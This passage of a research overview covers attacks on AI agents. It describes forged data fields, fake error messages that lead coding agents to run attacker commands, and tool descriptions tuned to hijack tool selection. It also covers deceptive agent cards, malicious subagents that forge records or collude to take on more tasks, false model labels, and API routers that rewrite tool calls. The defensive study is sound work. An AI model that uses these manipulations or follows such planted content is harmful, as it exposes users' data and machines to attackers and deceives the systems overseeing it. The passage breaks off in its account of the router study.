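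Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations when a code executor returned them, but only 1.8% when the same output appeared in the user's message. The set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the model could call tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust in the source. It does show that the models could reject these errors.

### False data that looks trustworthy

False facts can also come from tools that haven't been compromised. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who can only post a comment or send an email can make a model misidentify who wrote it. Geordie, a security company, cited the paper in *Context as the Attack Surface* as evidence that an agent's weak point is the context it trusts.

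The attack is possible because one tool result often mixes data from several origins. When an email tool returns a message, the mail service supplies the sender's address, but the sender writes the body. Choi and colleagues call data that the tool or service generates "trusted", and data that outsiders can write "untrusted". Formatting marks where each field begins and ends. If an attacker writes a body that imitates this formatting, the model sees a second email that seems to come from someone the user knows, while the tool still treats the whole body as plain text. Older injection attacks have to reproduce a separator exactly because ordinary software accepts nothing else, but language models also accepted rough imitations.

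The researchers express the difference from ordinary injection formally. Let *M* be the model, *I* its instructions, *D* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of *U*. When an injected order succeeds, the model behaves almost as if *A* had been among its instructions:

*M*(*I*, *D*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *D*, *U*)

When injected data succeeds, the model behaves almost as if *A* had been part of the trusted data:

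*M*(*I*, *D*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *D* + *A*, *U*)

In the second equation the instructions do not change, so a defence that only protects *I* has nothing to protect.

Choi and colleagues first tested six models from late 2025 on simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. When the results were in JSON, a common data format, attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time. When the results were simplified web pages, the rate ranged from 33.3%, for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to 100%, for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

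The researchers then ran GPT-5.2 as an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. Injected orders succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, and injected data succeeded in 49.1% of 108. Part of that gap may exist because the researchers had just invented the data attacks, whereas the orders came from a public benchmark that developers have had time to train against.

The defences they tested show what each one looks for:

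| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 50.0% | not compared here |
| Unpredictable codes added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Strict tracking of where all data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

The filter flagged 326 of the 935 orders and none of the 108 data attacks. A second model, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, let 94 of the 108 through. It flagged the other 14 for human review but identified the real cause in only one.

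Choi and colleagues also attacked real products. A product review led three browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, to click a button the attacker had chosen, such as "Buy Now", when they were trying to read more reviews. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran an outsider's command because they believed a project's maintainer had recommended it. They also merged harmful code into a project after reading a forged record of a code check that never took place.

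Asking the user for approval did not reliably help. Claude in Chrome's confirmation message did not show which button the agent was about to click. The coding agents showed the command but justified it with the same false premise, so a user would probably have approved it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. According to Geordie, a researcher behind the paper said none of the three had indicated that a fix was available or planned.

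Unpredictable codes help because an outsider cannot guess them. They would not protect against a hostile find_contact tool, which generates its own fields and so does not need to forge them. Under the paper's definition, the false address the tool returns would even count as trusted data.

### Steering an agent through its errors

Attackers can exploit error messages because agents are supposed to act on them. A coding agent would be of little use if it stopped at every failed command, so it reads the message, tries the most likely fix and continues. An attacker who writes the message can therefore influence what the agent tries.

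In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's security programme for AI systems, demonstrated that an error message can lead an agent to run harmful code. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, built a software project that looked ordinary and contained no openly malicious code, then asked Claude Code to get it running. The project's package was designed to fail with an error message naming a setup command that would supposedly solve the problem. Claude Code, which they said had "decided to fix an error", ran the command. The command fetched harmful code from outside the project and gave the researchers control of the computer with all the developer's permissions.

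This case falls between an order and a false claim. The message contained an instruction to run a command, but legitimate packages print similar messages every day, and a filter that blocked them all would make coding agents unusable. The message was also partly true, since the package didn't work until someone ran the command, but it was deceptive because the command did more than setup. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users everything a setup command will run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts download.

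0DIN's demonstration involved one agent and reported no success rate. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured a cruder version of the attack on ten models. Its malicious tools returned fake errors with instructions to take an unrelated action, such as stopping a running program, before the tool would work. On average, 39.2% of these attacks succeeded, ranging from 1.3% on GPT-5 to 85.3% on DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5's low rate is only weak evidence that it would resist 0DIN's version, because the step requested there looked like a normal part of the job.

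### From one tool's result to the next tool

A false result can do more damage once the agent passes it to another tool. In the report job, find_contact has no permission to send anything, but the agent copies the false address it returns into a call to send_email. That tool is uncompromised, and it delivers the summary to the false address.

*Les Dissonances* (2025) describes two ways a malicious tool can interfere with a legitimate one. If the agent calls the malicious tool first, its output can corrupt the legitimate tool's input. If the agent calls it afterwards, it can take the legitimate tool's output and return an altered version. One example posed as a validator of financial data, so an agent that called it to check its work would let the attacker control the final result.

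A result can also send the agent to a different tool. Zhang and colleagues tested a tool that returned a notice that it was no longer available and had been replaced by another. The replacement then requested information it did not need, such as the name of the model running the agent. The combined attack succeeded in 53.8% of cases on average and in 75.0% on GPT-5, which had almost never obeyed the fake errors. A likely reason is that the replacement notice reads as a plausible fact about the tools, whereas the errors contained irrelevant demands. The leaked information was fairly harmless, but the same redirection could send the agent to a more dangerous tool.

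Errors also build up over several steps. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it. Accuracy was above 98% when both tools worked and fell to 20–26% when both returned plausible errors.

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, tested malicious servers that steered agents towards more powerful tools, such as ones that send email or export documents. These attacks succeeded in 34.5% of runs across four models. They relied on the record of tool calls and the state of the system because an agent's own account can omit or misname the tools it used. One weakness was that servers accepted any recipient or destination the agent supplied. If send_email checked each recipient against an approved list, it could block a false address regardless of its source.

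### Malicious tools and their code

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied tools whose own code does harm. Such an attack succeeds only if a user installs the tool, the agent selects it for a task, and its code does something harmful. Earlier research had concentrated on installation and selection, which depend mostly on a tool's name and description.

The researchers listed 13 harmful behaviours and grouped them by the security property they violate: confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), integrity (keeping data and code correct) or availability (keeping the system usable).

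| Property | Harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending the user's requests to an outsider; saving them in a file for later theft; sending out local files; searching for credentials; misusing credentials |
| Integrity | Adding false records to the agent's memory or knowledge base; deleting files; deleting records; downloading an outsider's program |
| Availability | Overloading the main processor; overloading the graphics processor; delaying the tool's response; encrypting files |

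Hu and colleagues then tested how easily an attacker could produce such tools with a language model. Their system prompted a coding model to write a tool, ran it in a controlled environment to confirm that it did the intended harm, and rejected it if it was too similar to earlier ones. The system produced working tools for all 13 behaviours with every model they tried, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with their safety training intact. Each tool cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents with the commercial models. The researchers built 1,300 malicious tools with this system and another 5,727 by adding harmful code to real tools. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all still performed their advertised function.

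Existing scanners had trouble telling these tools from harmless ones. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, missed nearly all of them. Treating a tool as malicious if any of six scanners flagged it gave the best overall accuracy, 81.4%, but it also flagged between 51% and 82% of harmless projects, depending on category. Two researchers inspected 200 of the flagged harmless tools and found no malicious behaviour.

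The 13 behaviours do not include returning a false result. Hu and colleagues did not intend the list to be complete, but the omission matters because false results would be even harder for their methods to find. Their system confirms harm by looking for effects such as a deleted file, a network transfer or an overloaded processor, and a false address from find_contact causes none of these. They suggest that future scanners should check whether a tool's code matches its description, but find_contact is described as returning an email address, and it does. Its code may also contain nothing suspicious because, as *Les Dissonances* points out, an attacker can prepare the false information on a remote server and have the tool pass it on.

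### Is a false result just bad data?

One could object that none of this is a new security problem. Software has always received wrong data, address books have always gone out of date, and organisations already have methods for managing data quality.

Yang and colleagues altered tool results without modelling an attacker, and their findings apply equally to honest mistakes. A model receives the same wrong address whether an attacker planted it or someone forgot to update a record, so a check that catches one may also catch the other.

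However, an attacker will choose plausible errors, while accidental ones may be of any type. In the search tests, models adopted 68.0% of plausible false answers, 36.9% of invented names and implausible figures, and 12.6% of answers unrelated to the question. The style of the false text also matters. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that false passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled five older models more often (54.8%) than formal passages full of citations (42.4%).

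A tool can also mislead when the underlying data is correct. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, left the source tables intact and altered only what the tool returned. For instance, an agent might ask which store had the highest revenue and receive the right amount with the wrong store's name. The tables had at most 12 rows, so the agent could easily have looked up the answer itself. Across 118 tasks with a GPT model, the success rate still fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software used to run the agent.

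The difference between a compromised tool and an ordinary data fault matters most when an agent acts on a result without checking a second source. A person who looks up a colleague's address and sees an unfamiliar one may hesitate before sending a confidential report, but an agent under auto-approval sends it immediately. Whoever controls the lookup tool, find_contact, can then decide where the user's mail goes, which makes the agent a confused deputy without any planted command. A data fault may also send a report to the wrong person, but it doesn't give an outsider continuing control over the destination.

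Telling the agent to check its results helps only a little. When Yang and colleagues told six models to check conflicting results with more tool calls, adoption of false search results fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and adoption of false calculations fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. Tao and Yin found that rerunning the task helped a lot when the tool had returned only one false result, because the second attempt could reach correct data. When the tool kept returning false results, some agents checked and still adopted the wrong answer. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that persistent false results can leave an agent worse off than if its tools had returned no information.

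A useful check therefore needs a source the attacker does not control. Calling find_contact again would return the same false address, while a staff directory on a separate server might expose it. Even then, the agent has to give the correct source enough weight. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, one false passage among ten raised the share of wrong verdicts from 7.9% to 40.2%.

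## Steering which tool or agent gets a task

An attacker who can get an agent to choose the attacker's own tool does not need to corrupt a trusted one. Multi-agent systems have the same weakness, because an orchestrator decides which agent gets each part of a job. The agent and the orchestrator both choose largely on the basis of descriptions written by the owners of the tools and agents they are choosing between.

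The chosen tool or agent receives whatever the calling agent passes along with the task. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes a language model trained to write tools that agents choose first for a whole category of tasks. The agents then copy sensitive parts of their context into the tool's arguments.

### Retrieval and selection

An agent with a few tools can keep all their descriptions in its context, as in the report job. A platform with thousands of tools first has to search for the ones that look relevant, then choose among them. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) formally describes these two steps and introduces ToolHijacker, an attack on both.

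The tool library contains *n* documents, *D* = {*d*₁, …, *dₙ*}, each with a tool's name and description. When a user makes a request *q*, a program called a retriever converts the request and every document into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then keeps the *k* documents whose embeddings are closest to the request's:

*Dₖ* = the *k* documents *dᵢ* in *D* with the highest Sim(*f*(*q*), *g*(*dᵢ*))

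Here *f* and *g* are the encoders for requests and documents, and Sim measures how similar two embeddings are. In the next step, the language model *E* reads the request together with the shortlist and names one tool, *s*:

*E*(*q*, *Dₖ*) = *s*

Different kinds of text work at each of the two steps. The retriever only measures how closely a tool's text resembles the request, so boasting about quality does little to get the tool shortlisted. The model then compares the shortlisted tools, and a boast or an instruction to choose a particular tool can change which one it picks.

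Suppose a library has five tools, the shortlist holds two, and a user asks the agent to email a summary. Four tools are legitimate, and the attacker published the fifth, quick_mail. The table gives invented similarity scores for three versions of quick_mail's description.

| | Persuasive, but unlike the request | Like the request, but not persuasive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| send_email | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
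| schedule_email | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| find_contact | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| read_file | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| quick_mail (the attacker's) | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Shortlist | send_email, schedule_email | quick_mail, send_email | quick_mail, send_email |
| The model picks | send_email | send_email | quick_mail |

The persuasive description fails because it doesn't reach the shortlist, so the model never reads it. The description that resembles the request does reach the shortlist, but it gives the model no reason to choose quick_mail over an equally suitable tool.

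Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they split a malicious tool description they had written into two halves and tested each on GPT-4o. With only the half written for the retriever, the tool reached the shortlist every time, but the model picked it in only 5% of cases. With only the half written for the model, the tool reached the shortlist in 65% of cases and the model picked it in 63% of all cases, so the model nearly always picked the tool when it was shortlisted. With both halves, the model picked the tool in 99% of cases.

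A tool description that was just a command to output the tool's name succeeded in only 4.1% of cases on one benchmark, mainly because the retrieval step rarely shortlisted such text.

### Attacking a system the attacker cannot see

ToolHijacker assumes an attacker who can publish a tool and knows what kind of task to capture, such as questions about the weather. The attacker cannot see the other tools, the retriever, the model or the size of the shortlist, and cannot send the system test requests.

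The attacker therefore builds a small replica with five sample requests, some invented competing tools and a freely available model. A language model writes the retrieval half of the description by summarising what the sample requests have in common. It writes the selection half by drafting several variants, testing which ones the replica picks most often, and using the results to write the next round.

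The finished descriptions succeeded against GPT-4o 96.43% of the time on MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 genuine tools. Without the attack, GPT-4o had picked a suitable tool every time. On ToolBench, which has 9,650 genuine tools, the success rate was 85.14%, and a single malicious document reached a shortlist of five in about 95% of cases. Across all eight models and both benchmarks, success rates for this version of the attack ranged from 77.6% to 99.7%. Each benchmark covered only seven kinds of task, with 100 differently worded requests for each kind.

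Two models fine-tuned to ignore instructions in data still each chose the malicious tool more than 90% of the time. This kind of training does not help much because an agent is supposed to use tool descriptions when it chooses a tool.

In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is instead a legitimate provider who wants more business than its rivals. This provider can see competing tools and receives statistics on how often agents call its own. A language model rewrites the tool's name and description over ten rounds and keeps the version that agents choose most often. Each test offered five tools that could do the same job, with no retrieval step, so an even split would give each one 20% of the calls. The rewritten tool's average share rose to 81.6% with DeepSeek's chat model, but only to 34.0% with Llama 3.1.

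A tool's name, as well as its description, affected how often it was selected. In one test, two tools that were identical except for a final "1" or "2" in their names had very different selection rates.

*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) focuses on making manipulated tool descriptions look normal. Its method repeatedly rewrites a genuine tool's description, guided by examples that succeeded or failed and by a measure of how natural the wording is. With ten tools available, an agent running GPT-5, which was not used to develop the descriptions, chose the manipulated tool up to 92.13% of the time. With 20 tools, the success rate on the model used for development fell from about 88% to 80%.

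These descriptions were also hard to spot. None of the five detectors tested flagged more than 4.25% of them. People who ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6) gave them an average rank of 4.00, almost the same as the genuine description's 4.03. ToolHijacker's descriptions averaged 2.68, and one detector based on a language model flagged 85.3% of them.

The success rates from these three papers are not directly comparable, because the models, rival tools and attackers' knowledge all differed. *Spoofing the Toolbox* does compare its newer descriptions directly with ToolHijacker's. On models that neither method had used during development, the newer descriptions succeeded 81.9% of the time on average and ToolHijacker's 67.7%. Attackers can evidently make their text less conspicuous without giving up much success.

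### Persuasion or attack?

Every tool's maker wants agents to use it, so a description that wins calls is not necessarily an attack. The text can take at least four forms, shown here for an email tool:

- An honest description states that the tool sends email with attachments, and it does.
- An exaggeration calls it the best email tool available, which nobody can easily check.
- A false claim mentions an endorsement that the tool never received.
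- An embedded order tells the model to choose the tool whatever the alternatives are.

Real text often mixes these forms. Sneh and colleagues tested a fixed paragraph that called a tool the most effective one, claimed endorsement by OpenAI and more than 100,000 users, and told the agent to call it whenever possible. This paragraph worked better than their automated rewriting on five of the six models. On Grok 3 Mini, the paragraph raised a tool's average share of calls from 19.9% to 89.5%, but the experiment doesn't show which sentence caused the increase.

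Rewriting all the descriptions in neutral language reduced the paragraph's share on Grok 3 Mini to 22.7%. The rewriting was less effective against the automated attack, which still drew 63.3% of calls on gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, down from 73.6%. A likely reason is that the attack also put its bias into factual statements, which a change of tone doesn't remove.

Even an honest description can be part of an attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, studied skills, which are installable packages that add a capability to an agent. In their attack, an attacker publishes a skill and a ready-made prompt for other people to copy. The skill's description mentions technical details that the skill supports but rival descriptions leave out. The prompt includes requests for the same things in everyday language.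 Neither text includes instructions on which skill to use, but together they make the attacker's skill look like the best match to the agent.

Across eight models, the matched texts raised the skill's selection rate from 15.2% to 63.5%. In a direct comparison, they reached 73.5%, while open instructions to choose the skill reached 83.3%. Human reviewers blocked the open instructions in 91.4% of their judgements and the matched texts in 2.9%. The attack works only if a user has installed the skill and also copies the attacker's prompt, so it is harder to carry out than publishing a single tool.

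We therefore can't separate persuasion from manipulation by checking whether a description is true. It is more useful to apply the earlier test and ask whether the text gets calls that an honest description would not have. By that test, most of the tool's 81.6% share of calls in *ToolTweak* came from manipulation, since the tools were roughly interchangeable and an even split would have given each 20%.

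But the test does not show who is harmed. If the winning tool works as well as its rivals, the user may lose nothing, while competing providers lose income. Sneh and colleagues compare this to search engine optimisation, which means writing web pages so that they rank higher. The user is at risk when the winning tool is hostile or worse than its rivals, and the same wording can promote good and bad tools alike. A marketplace that bans only embedded instructions would catch the crudest manipulation but miss much of the wording that works.

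### Preferences planted in memory

An attacker can also steer the choice of tool by changing what the agent believes about the user. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent interacts with others and comes to remember an attacker's preference as its own user's. For example, the agent might remember that the user prefers a particular weather service, and so choose that service when several tools could provide a forecast.

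Dai and colleagues, in their work on argument manipulation, pointed out that choosing a tool and filling in its arguments are separate steps. Planted preferences can affect both. *Is it my preference?* describes another false preference, about how the user wants such tasks done. The attacker rewrites the description of one of the tool's arguments so that supplying private information seems to satisfy that preference.

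MemMorph, the memory attack described earlier, also steers the choice of tool, but the records it plants do not name the tool. A stated preference is more direct, and a user reading the agent's memory may recognise it more easily. But it is difficult for the agent to reject, because the agent is meant to follow the user's preferences.

### Agent cards

Orchestrators face a similar choice when they delegate work to agents run by other organisations. Under the Agent-to-Agent protocol, the owner of each agent publishes an agent card at a standard web address. The card is a machine-readable file that lists the agent's name, description, skills and technical details. The orchestrator downloads the cards of possible agents, adds their text to its context and decides which agent to call, without a person reviewing the cards. A card can therefore influence the orchestrator before its agent has done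 any work.

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. They classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein. It included, in the middle of ordinary marketing text, a statement that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests.

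The survey suggests that public agent cards are still rare and that openly malicious ones are rarer. It covered only cards at the standard address on public domains. The researchers judged each card by its text alone, so a dishonest agent with a plausible card would have counted as benign.

The researchers also drew up ten classes of attack, which they grouped by the attacker's aim:

| Aim | Classes of attack |
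|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Embedded orders; exaggerated claims that affect the ranking; text aimed at automated checkers |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Misleading skills; harmless-looking skills that are dangerous together; skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
| Evade detection | Look-alike characters; padding with irrelevant text; deceptive addresses; missing or contradictory fields |

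SECCARD is a scanner built to detect these attacks. It checks that a card has the required fields, applies fixed rules to find signs of an attack, such as look-alike characters, and has a separate language model judge the text. That model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it cannot make it take any action.

The researchers tested nine models as judges on 60 benign cards from the survey and ten altered versions of each, one for every class of attack. The best judge, GPT-5.5, detected 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). On a separate set of 260 fully invented malicious or suspicious cards, detection ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5.

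False alarms were a bigger problem on the full set of real cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, so an orchestrator that relied on it would reject nearly half of the benign agents it found.

The judges also detected exaggerated claims less reliably than embedded orders. On the invented cards, Claude Opus 4.8 detected 97% of the orders but only 57% of the exaggerated claims meant to influence the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini detected 97% and 31%, respectively. Promotional wording in tool descriptions was also harder to separate from honest text.

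Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured whether judges recognised manipulated cards, not whether the cards would have misled an orchestrator, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how much harm such cards could do. A digital signature would not solve the problem, because it proves who published a card, not that its claims are true.

### Subagents that take on more than their share

An agent already in a system can try to get involved in tasks unrelated to its role. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies this in systems where a supervisor (or orchestrator) coordinates subagents from different providers. One example is a phone assistant that delegates work to the agents of separate apps. An app's owner may want its agent to appear in more tasks for commercial reasons, and a malicious agent could use the extra involvement to see private information.

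The simulated system had one supervisor, nine subagents and 188 tasks. Each subagent had its own field, such as payments or messages, and the researchers decided in advance which subagents each task needed. For instance, sending a friend a good-morning message requires the message agent but not the payment agent. An attack succeeded if the supervisor involved the malicious subagent in a task outside its field, either by taking its advice on how to delegate the work or by letting it do the delegating.

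In the main tests, the malicious subagent had one chance to attack, during a task that belonged to it. The researchers tried six strategies and observed the next few tasks after each attack. The table gives success rates for three models, each running the supervisor and all the subagents.

| Strategy | What the malicious subagent does | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini-3.6-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
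| Self-claim | Claims a wider role without evidence | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| History forgery | Invents records of earlier tasks that went through it | 85% | 99% | 53% |
| Task forgery | Pretends that later requests belong to its own unfinished task | 85% | 96% | 26% |
| Peer deception | Misleads honest subagents into recommending it | 87% | 97% | 35% |
| Peer collusion | Has accomplices refuse work that does not come through it | 64% | 19% | 1% |
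| Web evidence | Refers the supervisor to a web page that the attacker controls | 66% | 79% | 35% |

Fabricated evidence usually made the attacks more effective, although claims without evidence worked almost as well on GPT-5.6-Sol. Recommendations from misled colleagues worked better than refusals by accomplices on all six models tested. On Kimi-K3, the success rates were 70% and 9%, respectively.

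To compare supervisors, the researchers also tested them all against the same attacker, Qwen3.8-Flash, one of the weaker attackers in their tests. When it relied only on its own messages, its success rate ranged from 32% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 73% against GPT-5.6-Sol. A capable supervisor was therefore not necessarily safe, though six models are too few to show that capability increases the risk.

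Users would often have had little reason to suspect anything, because a system can send Bob his message correctly and still let the payment agent see it. In these tests, the share of tasks completed correctly fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points for five of the supervisors, and by 11 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

Repeated attacks were more successful. With bare claims alone, success against Gemini-3.6-Flash reached 100% after three attacks in a continuous session. In one run of 100 tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, the attacks ended at task 63, but the malicious subagent's involvement kept rising while the false claims remained in the supervisor's memory, peaking at about 67% near task 80. Involvement then fell as ordinary tasks accumulated, but did not return to zero. This single run shows that the effect can persist, but not how often it does.

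The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried helped only in some cases:

- Telling the supervisor not to accept claims of authority from other agents reduced self-claim attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol from 83% to 26%. It had little effect on task forgery, and it made GPT-5.6-Sol more vulnerable to web evidence.
- Requiring all task assignments to go through the supervisor reduced task forgery on GPT-5.6-Sol from 85% to 52%. Peer deception still succeeded more than 85% of the time on both models tested, but the malicious subagent could only advise and no longer took over the delegation.
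- More reasoning had no consistent effect. For Qwen3.8-Flash, it steadily increased the success of task forgery.

Extra tool calls could be a warning sign. Successful attacks added an average of 4.43 per task compared with a clean run, while unsuccessful ones added 0.58. The researchers did not test how reliably a monitor could use this difference to detect attacks.

All the tested defences let the supervisor's model decide which subagents take part. The researchers concluded that such systems need explicit ways to enforce the limits of each agent's authority. They had already listed by hand which subagents were allowed in each task, so enforcing that list would have blocked the attack in this simulation. Real assistants receive requests that nobody has classified in advance, so the list would depend on another judgement, which could be wrong.

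### The label on a subagent

Harnesses often label each subagent with the model it runs on, which helps the orchestrator send difficult work to strong models and simple work to cheap ones. An attacker may be able to falsify these labels. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a label is wrong.

Each of their tasks had four subagents, one with a risky goal, such as following instructions hidden in a web page. The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent, which could show its model, whether that model was top-tier or cheaper, or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers ran eight orchestrators in three harnesses and collected 27,826 valid runs.

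The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that answer governed the action rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Some of the difference may not come from the labels, because the group of models behind them also changed in the paired examples the researchers describe.

Orchestrators also often acted on a risky answer when another subagent contradicted it. They did so in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates of 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 100% for Kimi-K2.6 in the same harness. Consulting more subagents did not reliably prevent this. When an orchestrator had consulted all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

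The risk spread less often when the orchestrator changed course before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than when it did so afterwards (56.5%). In one run, a subagent with a false family label ran a faulty cleaning program that deleted every cache directory. Another subagent checked the program only after the deletion.

Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements across the three harnesses, but final harm still rose slightly in two of them. Proving that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three. A verified label gives the orchestrator more reason to trust a subagent, but a subagent that really runs on the stated model can still have read a poisoned web page. Requiring a check before any change to the user's files improved most measures in two harnesses but worsened most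 in the third, which often failed to pass safer answers back to the orchestrator.

### Hijacking the flow of work between honest agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that a malicious web page or file can change which agent an orchestrator calls next, even if every agent is honest and correctly labelled.

The attack exploits the difference between the content agents produce and the reports they use to coordinate, such as error messages and progress updates. Suppose a user wants to read a file. The orchestrator asks a file agent to open it, but the file contains a fake security error, according to which the file must be run before it can be read. The file agent passes this on as its result. The orchestrator treats the error as real and asks another agent, which can execute code, to run the file. The attacker's code then takes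 control of the user's computer.

The researchers describe a run as a sequence of actions *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, each of which helps the orchestrator decide on the next. If action *Aₙ* reads the attacker's document *d′*, a successful attack replaces everything that would have followed:

*A*₁ → *A*₂ → … → *Aₙ*(*d′*) → the attacker's chosen actions

The user's task required the steps before *d′*, so nothing is wrong with the original plan or its agents. Triedman and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem. The file agent cannot run code, but the orchestrator trusts its report more than it would trust a stranger's file, and the orchestrator can call an agent that can run code.

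In tests of three popular open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, a malicious web page led the systems to run harmful code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran it every time. Older forms of indirect prompt injection almost never succeeded. The attack exploits the fact that orchestrators, like single agents, are supposed to deal with errors.

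These results come from early-2025 models and default settings, so the rates may differ today. The mechanism still worked in June 2026, when 0DIN demonstrated it on a single coding agent. With several agents, the false report also reaches the orchestrator without a visible link to the file it came from, which makes it harder for the orchestrator to recognise as an outsider's text.

Refusals by individual agents did not reliably stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, but the agent that handled files then wrote a version with a comment warning that it was dangerous and should not be run. The agent that executed code ran it.

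## Tampering between the agent and its model

An attacker can alter the messages between an agent and its model without changing the agent's tools. An API router, also called a gateway, carries these messages in both directions. If the router changes a tool call in the model's response, the harness runs a call that the model did not generate.

### Why encryption does not stop the router

Developers use routers because one account gives them access to models from many providers, and the router can switch models when one fails, spread the load and track spending. Some resellers also offer lower prices, or access in regions where providers restrict it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that the open-source router LiteLLM has been downloaded more than 240 million times from one software registry. OpenRouter,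 a commercial service, offers over 400 models from more than 60 providers.

Because the model's address is only a setting, malware that changes it can send the traffic through an attacker's router without the developer noticing.

Agents encrypt their requests with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, but the agent's TLS connection ends at the router. The router decrypts each request, picks a provider and opens a second encrypted connection to it. An eavesdropper on either connection would see only encrypted data, but the router has the full text of the prompts, files, tool descriptions and results, including any passwords they contain.

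*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a failure of trust rather than cryptography. Users agree to let the router read their messages but not to let it change what the agent does, and current agents can't grant the first permission without also granting the second.

A request may also pass through several routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the main study of malicious routers, gives the example of a reseller who buys access from an aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company running the model. The user chose only the reseller. If any router in the chain alters a message, the honest routers after it cannot detect the change.

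### A valid call with the wrong recipient

In the report job, the model reads the report on the second pass and outputs a call to send_email with the summary and the colleague's address. A malicious router replaces the address with the attacker's and passes the call on. The tool name and address format are still valid, so the harness accepts the call and the mail tool sends the summary to the attacker.

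Training the model to resist planted instructions wouldn't help, because the model received none. The provider's safety filters wouldn't help either, because they can only check the reply before the router changes it.

Luo and colleagues divide a reply *r* into two parts, (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the text a person reads and *c* is the part the harness executes. The router delivers an altered reply *r′* containing *c′*. The attack succeeds if

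exec(*c′*) ≠ exec(*c*) and view(*r′*) ≈ view(*r*)

Here exec is the resulting action, and view is everything a developer would inspect afterwards. The altered email meets the first condition because the summary goes to someone else. It meets the second only if the developer doesn't notice the unfamiliar address, so a subtle change to a long piece of code suits the attacker better.

The harness's log is also misleading. It contains the altered call, which matches the email the tool sent, so comparing the two shows no discrepancy. Only the provider's copy of the original reply would show that the call had been changed.

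The router can also hide the change from the model. On the third pass, the harness sends the whole conversation back through the router, which can restore the colleague's address before the conversation reaches the model. The model would then mistakenly tell the user that the colleague has the summary.

### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested whether routers do this. They bought access to 28 routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted storefronts, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities.

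The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside an isolated sandbox, where harmful commands could do no damage. The agent worked on tasks that normally involve running commands, installing packages and changing files. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned and recorded network connections, file changes and unusual processes. A second agent then reviewed the suspicious runs, because some routers rewrite calls for harmless reasons. They counted a router as malicious only if it had turned a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

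They also let bait pass through the routers. The bait included login keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS) that would reveal any later use, and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small sum.

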